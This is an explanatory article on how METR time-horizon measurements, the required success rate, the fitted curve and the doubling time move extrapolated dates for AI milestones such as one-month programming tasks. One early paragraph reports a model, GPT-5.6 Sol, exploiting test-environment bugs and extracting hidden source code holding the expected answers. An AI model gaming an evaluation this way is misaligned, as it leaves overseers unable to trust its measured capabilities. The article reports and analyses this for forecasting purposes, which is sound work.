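# How success-rate and target thresholds move extrapolated AI milestone dates

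## How does a success rate turn into a forecast date?

Trend extrapolation is one of the main methods for forecasting advanced AI. A forecaster takes a quantity that researchers have measured for several years, extends its growth into the future, and reports the date on which it crosses a threshold chosen to represent a milestone, such as AI that can do a month of programming without help. The date depends on how fast the quantity grows, where the forecaster sets the threshold, and how often an AI must succeed at a task to count as able to do it. The required success rate matters because current systems often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next.

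Many of these forecasts use measurements from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known metric, the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task, not the time the AI spends on it. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled human two hours.

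To turn a success rate into a calendar date, a forecaster has to choose what counts as a success, how often the AI must succeed, which curve links success to task length, how long the target task is, and which growth trend to extend.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

The procedure begins with a set of tasks and the time each takes a person. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Most came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, and 66 were single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, short enough to measure the weak models of 2019 and 2020. One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

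Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, made timed attempts at most of these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers estimated. The testers were new to the work, which can make a task take much longer. On a small set of METR's own code fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A one-month task in METR's sense is therefore closer to a month of work for a newcomer than for someone who knows the project.

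Each model then attempts every task several times. The original paper used about eight attempts per task, while *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR updates its figures, reports six. Each attempt counts as either a success or a failure. An HCAST attempt succeeds if it reaches the target score that the human testers also aimed for, and a RE-Bench attempt succeeds if it reaches the average score of human attempts lasting seven to nine hours.

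Cheating can make a model's horizon depend on how evaluators score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it exploiting bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Depending on how evaluators treat such attempts, the model's horizon is anywhere from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR regards none of these values as reliable. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed a one-month target under one scoring rule but was almost four doublings short under another.

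With the successes and failures in hand, METR fits a success curve to each model separately:

```
p = σ(β(ln h_50 − ln t))
```

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the length of the task in human time, and h_50 is the model's 50% horizon. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h_50, the two logarithms cancel and p is exactly one half. The fit finds the h_50 and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. In a March 2026 note, METR tried other reasonable curve shapes, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent.

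To read off the horizon at any other success rate, one fixes p and solves the same equation for t:

```
h_p = h_50 · ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)
```

At p = 0.5 the fraction is 1, so the formula gives h_50. At p = 0.8 the fraction is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h_50 multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β). The two horizons are further apart when β is smaller.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a convenient baseline for worked examples. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours (11 hours 59 minutes), and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. The 80% figure is inferred from METR's March note, which gives 1 hour 16 minutes after a correction for noise in the human times and puts this 9 percent above the uncorrected value. The two horizons imply a β of about 0.59.

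METR writes only "log", but its formula for h_p requires the natural logarithm. Fitting the same data against log2 of task length gives a slope ln 2 (about 0.69) times as large, which is 0.41 for Opus 4.6. Using 0.41 in the formula above gives an 80% horizon of 25 minutes instead of 70. If the horizon doubles every four months, this error makes the forecast date for an 80% success rate about half a year later.

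The curve also shows how much the forecast date depends on the chosen success rate. Extended to 167 hours, Opus 4.6's curve predicts success on about 17 percent of one-month tasks. A forecaster who accepted a success rate of one in six would therefore have to conclude that one-month AI arrived in February 2026. The 17 percent estimate is not very reliable, however, because METR's suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so there is no data to constrain the curve beyond that length.

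### From a horizon to a date

A single model's horizon is tied only to that model's release date, so a forecast needs a trend across models. Kwa and colleagues took the best models of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in 2025, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Such a line means that the horizon grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time, D. They estimated D at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For 80% horizons they found a similar D of 204 days, which is why forecasters usually apply one D to every success rate.

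Extending the line to a target gives the crossing date:

```
crossing date = t0 + D · log2(H*/h_p)
```

In this formula, t0 is the calendar date on which the best models had the horizon h_p, and is unrelated to the task length t. H* is the target horizon, the task length at which the forecaster considers the milestone reached. The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings from h_p to H*, and D converts those doublings into time.

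In the baseline, t0 is February 2026, h_p is the 50% horizon of 12 hours, and H* is one work-month of 167 hours. The target is 13.9 times the horizon, or 3.8 doublings away. If the doubling time D is four months, the horizon reaches the target in about 15 months, around May 2027. If D is seven months, it takes nearly 27 months, until spring 2028.

The target and the horizon are inside the logarithm, so doubling the target, or finding that the true horizon is half as long as reported, adds exactly one doubling time, D, to the wait. D multiplies the whole logarithm, so an error in D shifts the date more when the target is further away. A given percentage error in the horizon shifts the date by the same number of months however far away the target is.

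The forecast date also depends on the choice of t0 and h_p. The worked example starts the line at one model's measured point, whereas METR's regression is fitted to all the models, and the best model at a given time may lie above or below the fitted line. In 2025 the frontier model was o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Starting from o3's point with a doubling time of 207 days gives a one-month horizon at about the end of 2028, while Kwa and colleagues gave a central estimate of mid-2029. The dates probably differ because o3 was well above the long-run trend, so a line that starts from it reaches one month earlier than the fitted line does.

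Measurement error in the starting horizon also affects the forecast date, and for Opus 4.6 that error is large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's 50% horizon. With the target and the four-month doubling time held fixed, starting from 5.3 hours puts the one-month crossing in October 2027, while starting from 66 hours puts it in July 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval is lopsided because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, and METR can locate the limit of a model's ability only with tasks that the model fails.

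Cotra, who works at METR, also made an extrapolation that quickly became outdated. In January 2026, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up and raised her median forecast to 24 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 followed within weeks, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative. It was hard to tell at the time whether the jump reflected faster progress or noise. Lee thought the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

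These calculations assume that the doubling time, D, is constant. Some forecasters prefer a superexponential trend, in which the doubling time shrinks, for instance because AI begins to speed up AI research. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The 3.8 doublings to a work-month then take about 13 months instead of 15. The difference grows for longer targets, because the shrinking intervals never add up to more than 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around June 2029, and every target, however long, has a crossing date before then.

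METR uses an exponential trend. When it compared curves on models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a superexponential curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). It rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and without a slowdown in the data, small differences between early points produce very different ceilings. The exponential is a reasonable default, but it can't rule out a change in trend that began after early 2025. Kwa and colleagues expected that AI's contribution to AI research would more likely speed growth up than slow it down.

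### Current horizons and doubling times

METR has revised its suite since the original paper. In January 2026 METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0, the 170-task version, with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed humans on only five of those and estimated the rest. The new suite changed the trend as well as the individual horizons:

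| Models released since | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.0 | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges are METR's confidence intervals. The two figures in the 2019 row match closely partly because the newer one still uses the old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. From 2023 on, the change comes mainly from the new mix of tasks, which lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, making the trend line steeper. A doubling time of four months, about 122 days, lies between the newer figures for 2023 and 2024. Seven months is METR's rounding of the long-run value, and it is slightly pessimistic because 197 days is closer to six and a half months.

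In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure that had made every success curve too shallow. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, and that the doubling time since 2023 is now about 129 days. In the crossing-date formula, the lower horizon delays the forecast date by a little over a month.

The next strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, reached the limit of what METR's task suite can measure. It joined the tracker in May 2026 with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. This is a good reason to keep Opus 4.6 as the baseline even though stronger models exist, because its horizon, though uncertain, is an estimate rather than a lower bound. A one-month target is also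 more than five times as long as the longest task in the suite on which anyone has tested these models, so the forecast extrapolates in task length as well as in time.

METR has since widened its methods. For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest in training a small language model quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's latest capability update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them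 to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Figures from OpenAI point to a similar weakness. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and at 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on that work is at most a few hours, well below Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's suite in February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes data like these as proof that the METR trend misleads people about real research. Part of the gap probably comes from how tasks are timed, since an experienced researcher needs far less time for a task than METR's newcomers do. That might explain a tenfold difference, but Naam puts the gap at the 80% level well above that. A forecaster who wants a date for automated research, rather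 than for a score on METR's tasks, would have to start from a much lower h_p and would also need a doubling time for that kind of work.

The human times are a weak point even within METR's own suite. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time, D, moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one human tester and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10 percent change in D moves the baseline forecast of May 2027 by about six weeks, and a factor of 2.3 in the horizon moves it by nearly five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger testers took on the harder tasks, a bias that could change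 the doubling time itself.

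## How much later is the date if 80 percent success is required?

If horizons double every four months, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent moves the forecast for one-month tasks from May 2027 to late June 2028, between 13 and 14 months later. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, 3.8 doublings short of the one-month target, and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, 7.2 doublings short.

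This delay is the lag. Subtracting one crossing date from the other gives

```
lag = D · log2(H*/h_80) − D · log2(H*/h_50)
    = D · log2(h_50/h_80)
```

If the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate, the lag between them does not depend on the target H*. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent then delays a one-day target by the same number of months as a one-year target. On a chart of log horizon against date, the two trends are parallel lines, and the lag is the horizontal distance between them.

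On METR's success curve, h_50/h_80 is 4^(1/β). The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is 2/β, so the lag is also 2D/β. The lag is long when β is small because the success rate on any given task then rises slowly as AI improves. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of fixed length by 2^β, which is about 1.5 for Opus 4.6. If the best AI has a 50 percent success rate on a one-month task in May 2027, its success rate is about 60 percent in September 2027, 70 percent in January 2028 and 77 percent in May 2028, and it reaches 80 percent six weeks after that.

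Everything therefore depends on the doubling time and on the ratio of the two horizons:

| h_50/h_80 | Doublings | Lag if D = 4 months | Lag if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 7 | 2.8 | 11 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |

A true ratio of 10 instead of 5 would change the date by four months on a fast trend and seven months on a slow one.

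### How far apart the two horizons are

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. The two doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days for the 80% horizon and every 207 for the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon trailed the 50% horizon by 14 to 18 months. Adding that lag to their mid-2029 estimate for one-month AI puts 80% success in the second half of 2030.

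That ratio was probably somewhat too large. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting error METR corrected in March 2026 was a penalty on steep slopes, which had lowered all models' 80% horizons, especially those of earlier models. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted METR's public data without the penalty. On Time Horizon 1.0, the original paper's suite, the slope β is 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, which implies ratios of 3.7 and 3.5, at or just below the bottom of the published range.

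The ratio of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon is less certain. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein, gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, which predates Time Horizon 1.1. Zhao's slope for the model on the older suite is below 1, so its ratio there is above 4. In an online discussion in early 2026, Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper, said METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes for what he took to be Opus 4.5. Those two horizons give a ratio of about 7, but they may come from different suites.

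| AI | Suite | 50% horizon | Ratio to 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models up to o3 (Kwa and colleagues) | 1.0 | up to 110 minutes | 4 to 6 |
| o3 (Zhao's slope) | 1.0 | 110 minutes | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 (Zhao's slope) | 1.0 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 4 hours 50 minutes | above 4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 12 hours | about 10 |
| Mythos Preview | 1.1 | at least 16 hours | unknown |

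Some of the apparent drop in consistency among newer models in the table comes from a change in the test. A ratio below 4 requires a slope above 1. In Zhao's fits, 15 of 32 models had such a slope on Time Horizon 1.0, but only 1 of 20 did on Time Horizon 1.1. The comparison is imperfect because the sets of models differ, but it suggests that the newer mix of tasks flattens the curves. Comparing the ratio of 5 from 2025 with the ratio of 10 for Opus 4.6 therefore mixes a change in AI with a change in METR's tasks.

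The figure of 10 is uncertain, partly because human task times are noisy. According to METR, 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Such errors pull the 80 percent horizon down. If a five-hour task is labeled as 30 minutes, an AI's failure on it looks like a failure on a short task. Labeling a short task as long has less effect, because a success on it barely changes where the curve crosses 80 percent.

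METR estimated the size of the effect by adding more random noise to the task lengths, recording how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio between them falls to 6, and with a doubling time of four months, the lag between the 50% and 80% dates falls from 13.5 months to a little over 10. Most of that change comes from the 50% date, which slips from May to the end of July 2027, while the 80% date comes forward by only about two weeks. A smaller ratio therefore doesn't always mean that reliable AI is nearer, since it can also result from a later 50% date.

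METR warns against relying on these adjusted values. It could not rule out that noise has no effect on the 50% horizon, or that the true value is 60 percent lower. The choice of tasks matters about as much. Using only the tasks that METR has never published cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes and its 80% horizon to about 51 minutes, a ratio between 8 and 9. A fit that gives all models the same slope implies a ratio of about 5, and METR found that this fit best predicted results on unseen tasks. The defensible range of ratios for Opus 4.6 is therefore roughly 5 to 10, which puts the 80% date 9 to 13 months later if the horizon doubles every four months.

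Mythos Preview can't establish the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, because its 50% horizon is a lower bound. Even with a precise 80% horizon, the ratio would be only a lower bound. METR also tested an early checkpoint of the model. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR and wrote its March note, says this checkpoint seems notably less capable than the version Anthropic launched in April.

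### When the trends are not parallel

The lag is the same for every target only if the 50% and 80% horizons share a doubling time. If they do not, the formula gains a term:

```
lag = D_50 · log2(h_50/h_80) + (D_80 − D_50) · log2(H*/h_80)
```

If the 80% and 50% horizons double at different rates, the lag between their dates depends on the target. Suppose that, starting from Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon doubles every 4.4 months and the 50% horizon every four. Compared with both doubling every four months, the lag is nearly three months longer for a one-month target and more than four months longer for a target of a working year. In the doubling times from 2025, the 80% horizon's is three days shorter than the 50% horizon's. Over the roughly nine doublings from o3's 80% horizon to a work-month, that brings the 80% date forward by less than a month.

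The lag would be much longer if the ratio really had grown from 5 to 10 within a year. With the 50% horizon doubling three times in that year, the 80% horizon would have doubled only twice, or once every six months. Extending both trends from Opus 4.6 puts 80 percent success on one-month tasks in September 2029, about 28 months after 50 percent success. That lag is twice as long as under parallel trends.

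There is reason to doubt that such a divergence could last, because two success curves with different slopes always cross somewhere. If newer models have ever flatter curves, a newer model's predicted success rate is lower than an older one's on tasks shorter than the crossing point. If the trends kept diverging for years, they would imply that AI was getting worse at tasks that take a person one second. Curves can flatten for a while, or appear to flatten because the task suite changed, but continued flattening is a poor assumption for a long extrapolation.

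The statistical evidence also favours a common slope. The more METR pulled each model's slope towards the average of all models, the better it predicted results on held-out tasks, so the differences between individual slopes seem to be mostly noise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) repeated the test with 26 AIs on Time Horizon 1.1, and the common slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

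METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the curve's shape from the data and found a nearly flat stretch, in which tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. An AI therefore gets from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The 50% horizon crosses this stretch before the 80% horizon does, so the ratio between them grows and then shrinks. The two trends are therefore not parallel there, even if the AI's underlying ability grows at a steady rate.

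Fortunately the lag is less fragile than the ratio. In the simpler of their two models, the log-odds of success are

```
ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log2 t)
```

where α is the AI's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. For a fixed target, f stays the same. Success on that target climbs from 50 to 80 percent when α has risen by ln 4, or about 1.4, whatever the shape of f and whatever the target. If ability rises by g per month, the lag is (ln 4)/g months. Uneven difficulty changes when AI reaches one-month tasks, but it leaves the wait between half-reliable and 80 percent reliable performance alone. Nguyen and Fithian found that the ability estimates from their fuller model, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's log horizons. That makes the steady growth in METR's chart decent evidence of steady growth in α.

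METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar and expects trends at higher success rates to be similar too. The doubling times of 204 and 207 days cover models only up to o3, so they can't show whether the slopes have held for later models. Using one doubling time for both horizons is still the best-supported choice. A forecaster who suspects that the 80% trend is slower would need to add months in proportion to the number of doublings left.

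### What the 80 percent refers to

An 80 percent success rate on one-hour tasks could mean that an AI has an 80 percent chance of solving each one, or that it always solves four-fifths of them and never solves the rest. METR's curve can't be used to distinguish these cases, because its only input about a task is how long it takes a person.

Jonas Moss addressed this problem in February 2026 with an item-response model, which examiners use to separate students' ability from the difficulty of questions. In Moss's version, each AI has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random deviation, so tasks of equal length can be easy or hard for AI. Moss estimated that one standard deviation of this deviation is equivalent to a 4.7-fold change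 in length. A 10-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical 47-minute task, and one that is two standard deviations harder is as hard as a typical task of nearly four hours.

Because tasks of the same length vary this much in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. It can be the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty (typical success), or the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a randomly chosen task (marginal success). Someone about to give an AI an arbitrary job wants to know the marginal success.

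The horizon for typical tasks and the horizon averaged over tasks of varying difficulty are the same at 50 percent, because harder tasks lose as much probability of success as equally easier ones gain. They differ at 80 percent, where the chance of success can rise by at most 20 points but fall by up to 80. Suppose an AI's 80% horizon on typical tasks is a third of its 50% horizon. At that 80% horizon, a task one standard deviation easier than typical has a 97 percent chance of success, a gain of 17 points, while a task one standard deviation harder has a 36 percent chance, a loss of 44. Success averaged over all tasks of that length is only about 70 percent, so the tasks must be shorter for the average to reach 80 percent.

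According to Zhao, this variation moves the 80% horizon by about an order of magnitude in Moss's model. For the model that Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, the typical 80% horizon was around 110 minutes and the marginal one was about 5 minutes. For the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 21 minutes and less than one minute. Starting from a horizon one-tenth as long adds 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months if the doubling time is four months and 23 months if it is seven. If METR's 80% horizons described typical tasks, a forecaster interested in random tasks would have to add that delay to the lag. In Moss's projections, the difference was 0.9 years for a pair of superexponential trends and about 1.7 years for a constant doubling time.

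Moss had described METR's figure as roughly the typical one. Kwa replied that it is closer to the marginal one, because METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including the hard ones. The spread in difficulty is already in the data and makes the curve flatter. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so it cannot produce the typical value. Barry agreed with Kwa. Moss conceded that the original description was wrong, but doubted that METR's curve captures the marginal value properly without explicitly averaging over difficulties.

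The argument about method seems right, but the numbers don't fit it well. METR's value for the same model was 42 minutes, which is proportionally much closer to Moss's typical horizon of 110 minutes than to the marginal horizon of 5 minutes. If METR's method approximates marginal success, either the approximation is bad or Moss's marginal horizon is too short.

The second explanation looks more likely. A 4.7-fold spread in difficulty cannot produce a tenfold gap by itself. If all tasks had the same discrimination, averaging over that spread would shorten the 80% horizon about twofold in the example above, and at most 3.7-fold however steep the curve was. The rest of Moss's gap must have another source, possibly the variation in discrimination between tasks. Kwa could not say why the marginal value was so low. Barry suspected that the cause was the tasks whose lengths researchers had only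 estimated. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which inflates the spread. Moss expected the gap to shrink in a model that allowed for errors in the human times.

Barry built his own Bayesian model, which averages over difficulty and defines the horizon only on tasks that people had completed. Its 80% horizons for the best recent AI models were about twice METR's on Time Horizon 1.0 data, though mostly within the range of uncertainty. Its 50% horizons were often somewhat higher too. Doubling the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 would move the 80% date from late June 2028 to late February 2028, on a four-month doubling trend.

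Nguyen and Fithian provide an independent check with a fuller model, which gives each task its own difficulty, lets the spread of difficulties vary with task length, and averages over those difficulties to get marginal success. For the strongest AIs, its curves nearly coincide with those from a plain logistic fit with a common slope. Explicit averaging therefore leaves the ratio for the best models near 5, whereas Moss's marginal value for Opus 4.5 would imply a ratio of more than 50. On this evidence, a forecaster can treat METR's 80% horizon as roughly marginal and need not add another year for hard tasks.

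### When every attempt must succeed

A marginal success rate still doesn't show whether an AI that has solved a task once will solve it again. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, the model succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin flip, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3 percent of the time.

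Across METR's data, failures cluster on particular tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of runs by one AI on one task were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. The common-slope fit predicts only about 60 percent if attempts are independent and all tasks of a given length are equally hard. The prediction is as high as 60 percent because many of the tasks are far too easy or far too hard for the AI attempting them.

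A more mundane explanation would be that METR launches many attempts together, so a fault in the testing setup spoils them all. Zhao compared pairs of attempts from the same batch with pairs from batches started at different times. Pooled over all models, same-batch pairs did not clearly agree more than the others. But the test is weak, because in simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the excess at most 13 percent of the time.

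A stricter definition of success requires the AI to solve a task on every one of several attempts. Researchers already score some agent benchmarks this way. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts but solved only 25 percent of the tasks in all eight of eight attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, that share would have been 2 percent. Princeton researchers likewise report that all the models they tested showed a substantial gap between solving a task at least once and solving it on every run.

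Alfredo Merlet Echavarría applied the rule to METR's data in an October 2026 preprint, whose results Zhao reports. He calculated the task length at which an AI has a 50 percent chance of succeeding in all of four runs. Averaged over models, the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.33 times as long as this one on Time Horizon 1.0 and 2.39 times as long on Time Horizon 1.1. Using this ratio in place of h_50/h_80 in the lag formula gives a lag of about five months if the doubling time is four months, and between eight and nine months if it is seven.

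Requiring four successes in a row therefore delays the date less than requiring 80 percent success, because successes cluster, meaning that an AI that can solve a task at all usually solves it repeatedly. If attempts were independent and tasks of equal length were equally hard, an AI would need an 84 percent success rate on single attempts to have an even chance of four in a row. For Opus 4.6, that would mean a four-run horizon of about 44 minutes, but the average ratio of 2.39 suggests about five hours. Under the four-run test, the AI loses credit for tasks with mixed results but keeps it for tasks it solves consistently. To meet the 80 percent requirement, it must also start solving tasks on which it now always fails.

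The four-run ratio varies with the models and tasks. Zhao's estimates imply a median of about 2 for the strongest models on Time Horizon 1.1, which would reduce the delay to four months if the time horizon doubles every four months. The median for all 20 models on that suite is 2.5, and it rises to about 2.9 on tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

A forecaster can also impose both requirements and ask when AI will have an 80 percent chance of solving a random one-month task four times out of four. In Zhao's model, the curve for repeated success is the ordinary curve shifted to shorter task lengths, so the two ratios multiply. This rests on assumptions that METR's data cannot verify, including that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Ratios of 10 for the success rate and 2.39 for the four runs reduce the starting horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours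 to about half an hour. With a four-month doubling time, the crossing date for a one-month task moves from May 2027 to the end of November 2028.

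## What happens to the date at 95 or 99 percent success?

With a four-month doubling time, requiring 95 percent success instead of 50 delays the forecast date for one-month tasks by 15 to 30 months, depending on which common success curve the forecaster uses. Requiring 99 percent delays it by two to four years under those same curves and by decades under another. If the curve levels off at 98 percent, AI never reaches the 99 percent threshold. The estimates differ so much because they depend on the top of the success curve, where an AI fails once in a hundred attempts, and METR's data barely constrain that part of the curve.

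### Curves that agree in the middle and part at the top

METR's curve is a log-logistic, in which the odds of failure grow as a fixed power of task length. Researchers who reanalysed METR's data have tried several others, each with its own formula for the horizon at success rate p:

```
exponential                  h_p = h_50 · ln(1/p) / ln 2
Weibull                      h_p = h_50 · (ln(1/p) / ln 2)^(1/κ)
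Cauchy                       h_p = h_50 · exp(−tan(π(p − 1/2)) / β)
log-logistic with ceiling c  h_p = h_50 · ((c/p − 1) / (2c − 1))^(1/β)
```

The exponential curve has no adjustable slope, so an AI that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks and an eighth of the time on three-hour tasks. The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter, κ. At κ = 1 it is the exponential, and a smaller κ spreads the decline over a wider range of task lengths. The Cauchy curve has thick tails, so it allows for many more failures on very short tasks. The last curve multiplies METR's by a ceiling c, such as 0.995, so that even the easiest task carries some risk of failure. If p is at or above c, no task is short enough to reach p, and the horizon does not exist.

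The table compares these curves with their slopes set so that the 50% horizon is ten times the 80% horizon, as in METR's fit for Opus 4.6. The exponential can't be adjusted this way because its ratio is always 3.1.

| Curve | h_50/h_95 | Lag to 95%, D = 4 months | h_50/h_99 | Lag to 99%, D = 4 months | Lag to 99%, D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 14 | 15 months | 69 | 24 months | 43 months |
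| Log-logistic | 130 | 28 months | 2,100 | 44 months | 77 months |
| Weibull | 200 | 31 months | 5,400 | 50 months | 87 months |
| Log-logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 150 | 29 months | 5,800 | 50 months | 88 months |
| Log-logistic, 98% ceiling | 230 | 31 months | none | never | never |
| Cauchy | 39,000 | 61 months | about 10^23 | 26 years | 45 years |

The 99 percent horizon is 6 doublings behind the 50 percent horizon on the exponential curve, 11 on the log-logistic and 12 on the Weibull. If the horizon doubles every four months starting from Opus 4.6, an AI reaches 99 percent success on one-month tasks in May 2029 on the exponential curve, January 2031 on the log-logistic, mid-2031 on the Weibull and the end of 2052 on the Cauchy.

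At 95 percent success, the log-logistic, the Weibull and the two curves with ceilings give lags within three months of each other. A 95 percent date therefore depends much less on the choice of curve than a 99 percent date does, provided the forecaster has the right slope and the tails are not as thick as the Cauchy's.

For Opus 4.6, the exponential curve implies a 99% horizon of 10 minutes, the log-logistic 21 seconds and the Weibull 8 seconds. The Cauchy curve implies less than a billionth of a billionth of a second, which is too short for any task. This is a reason to distrust the Cauchy curve at this success rate, though it doesn't show which of the other curves is right.

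If Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the exponential curve puts its 80% horizon at almost four hours, but METR estimates about 70 minutes. The curve's early date for 99 percent success therefore comes largely from a slope that doesn't fit Opus 4.6.

When the measured slope is steep, the choice between an exponential and a log-logistic curve hardly matters. Zhao's slopes for o3 and GPT-5 on METR's older task suite give log-logistic h_50/h_99 ratios of 74 and 63, close to the exponential's 69. On the newer suite, GPT-5's log-logistic ratio is about 325. If horizons double every four months, the change of suite alone lengthens GPT-5's lag between 50 and 99 percent success from 24 to 33 months.

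On a log-logistic curve, the date for 99 percent success comes 6.6D/β after the date for 50 percent, and the date for 80 percent comes 2D/β after it. An error in the slope therefore changes the 99 percent lag by 3.3 times as many months as the 80 percent lag. For Opus 4.6, a slope estimate that is 10 percent too shallow makes the 99 percent lag more than four months too long.

### From half-lives to falling hazards

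One way to choose a curve is to ask how AI agents fail. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that they fail at a constant rate per minute of work, counted in the minutes a human would need. In survival analysis, this rate is called the hazard, the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next moment. If the hazard is constant, success falls exponentially with task length, and an AI's 50% horizon is its half-life.

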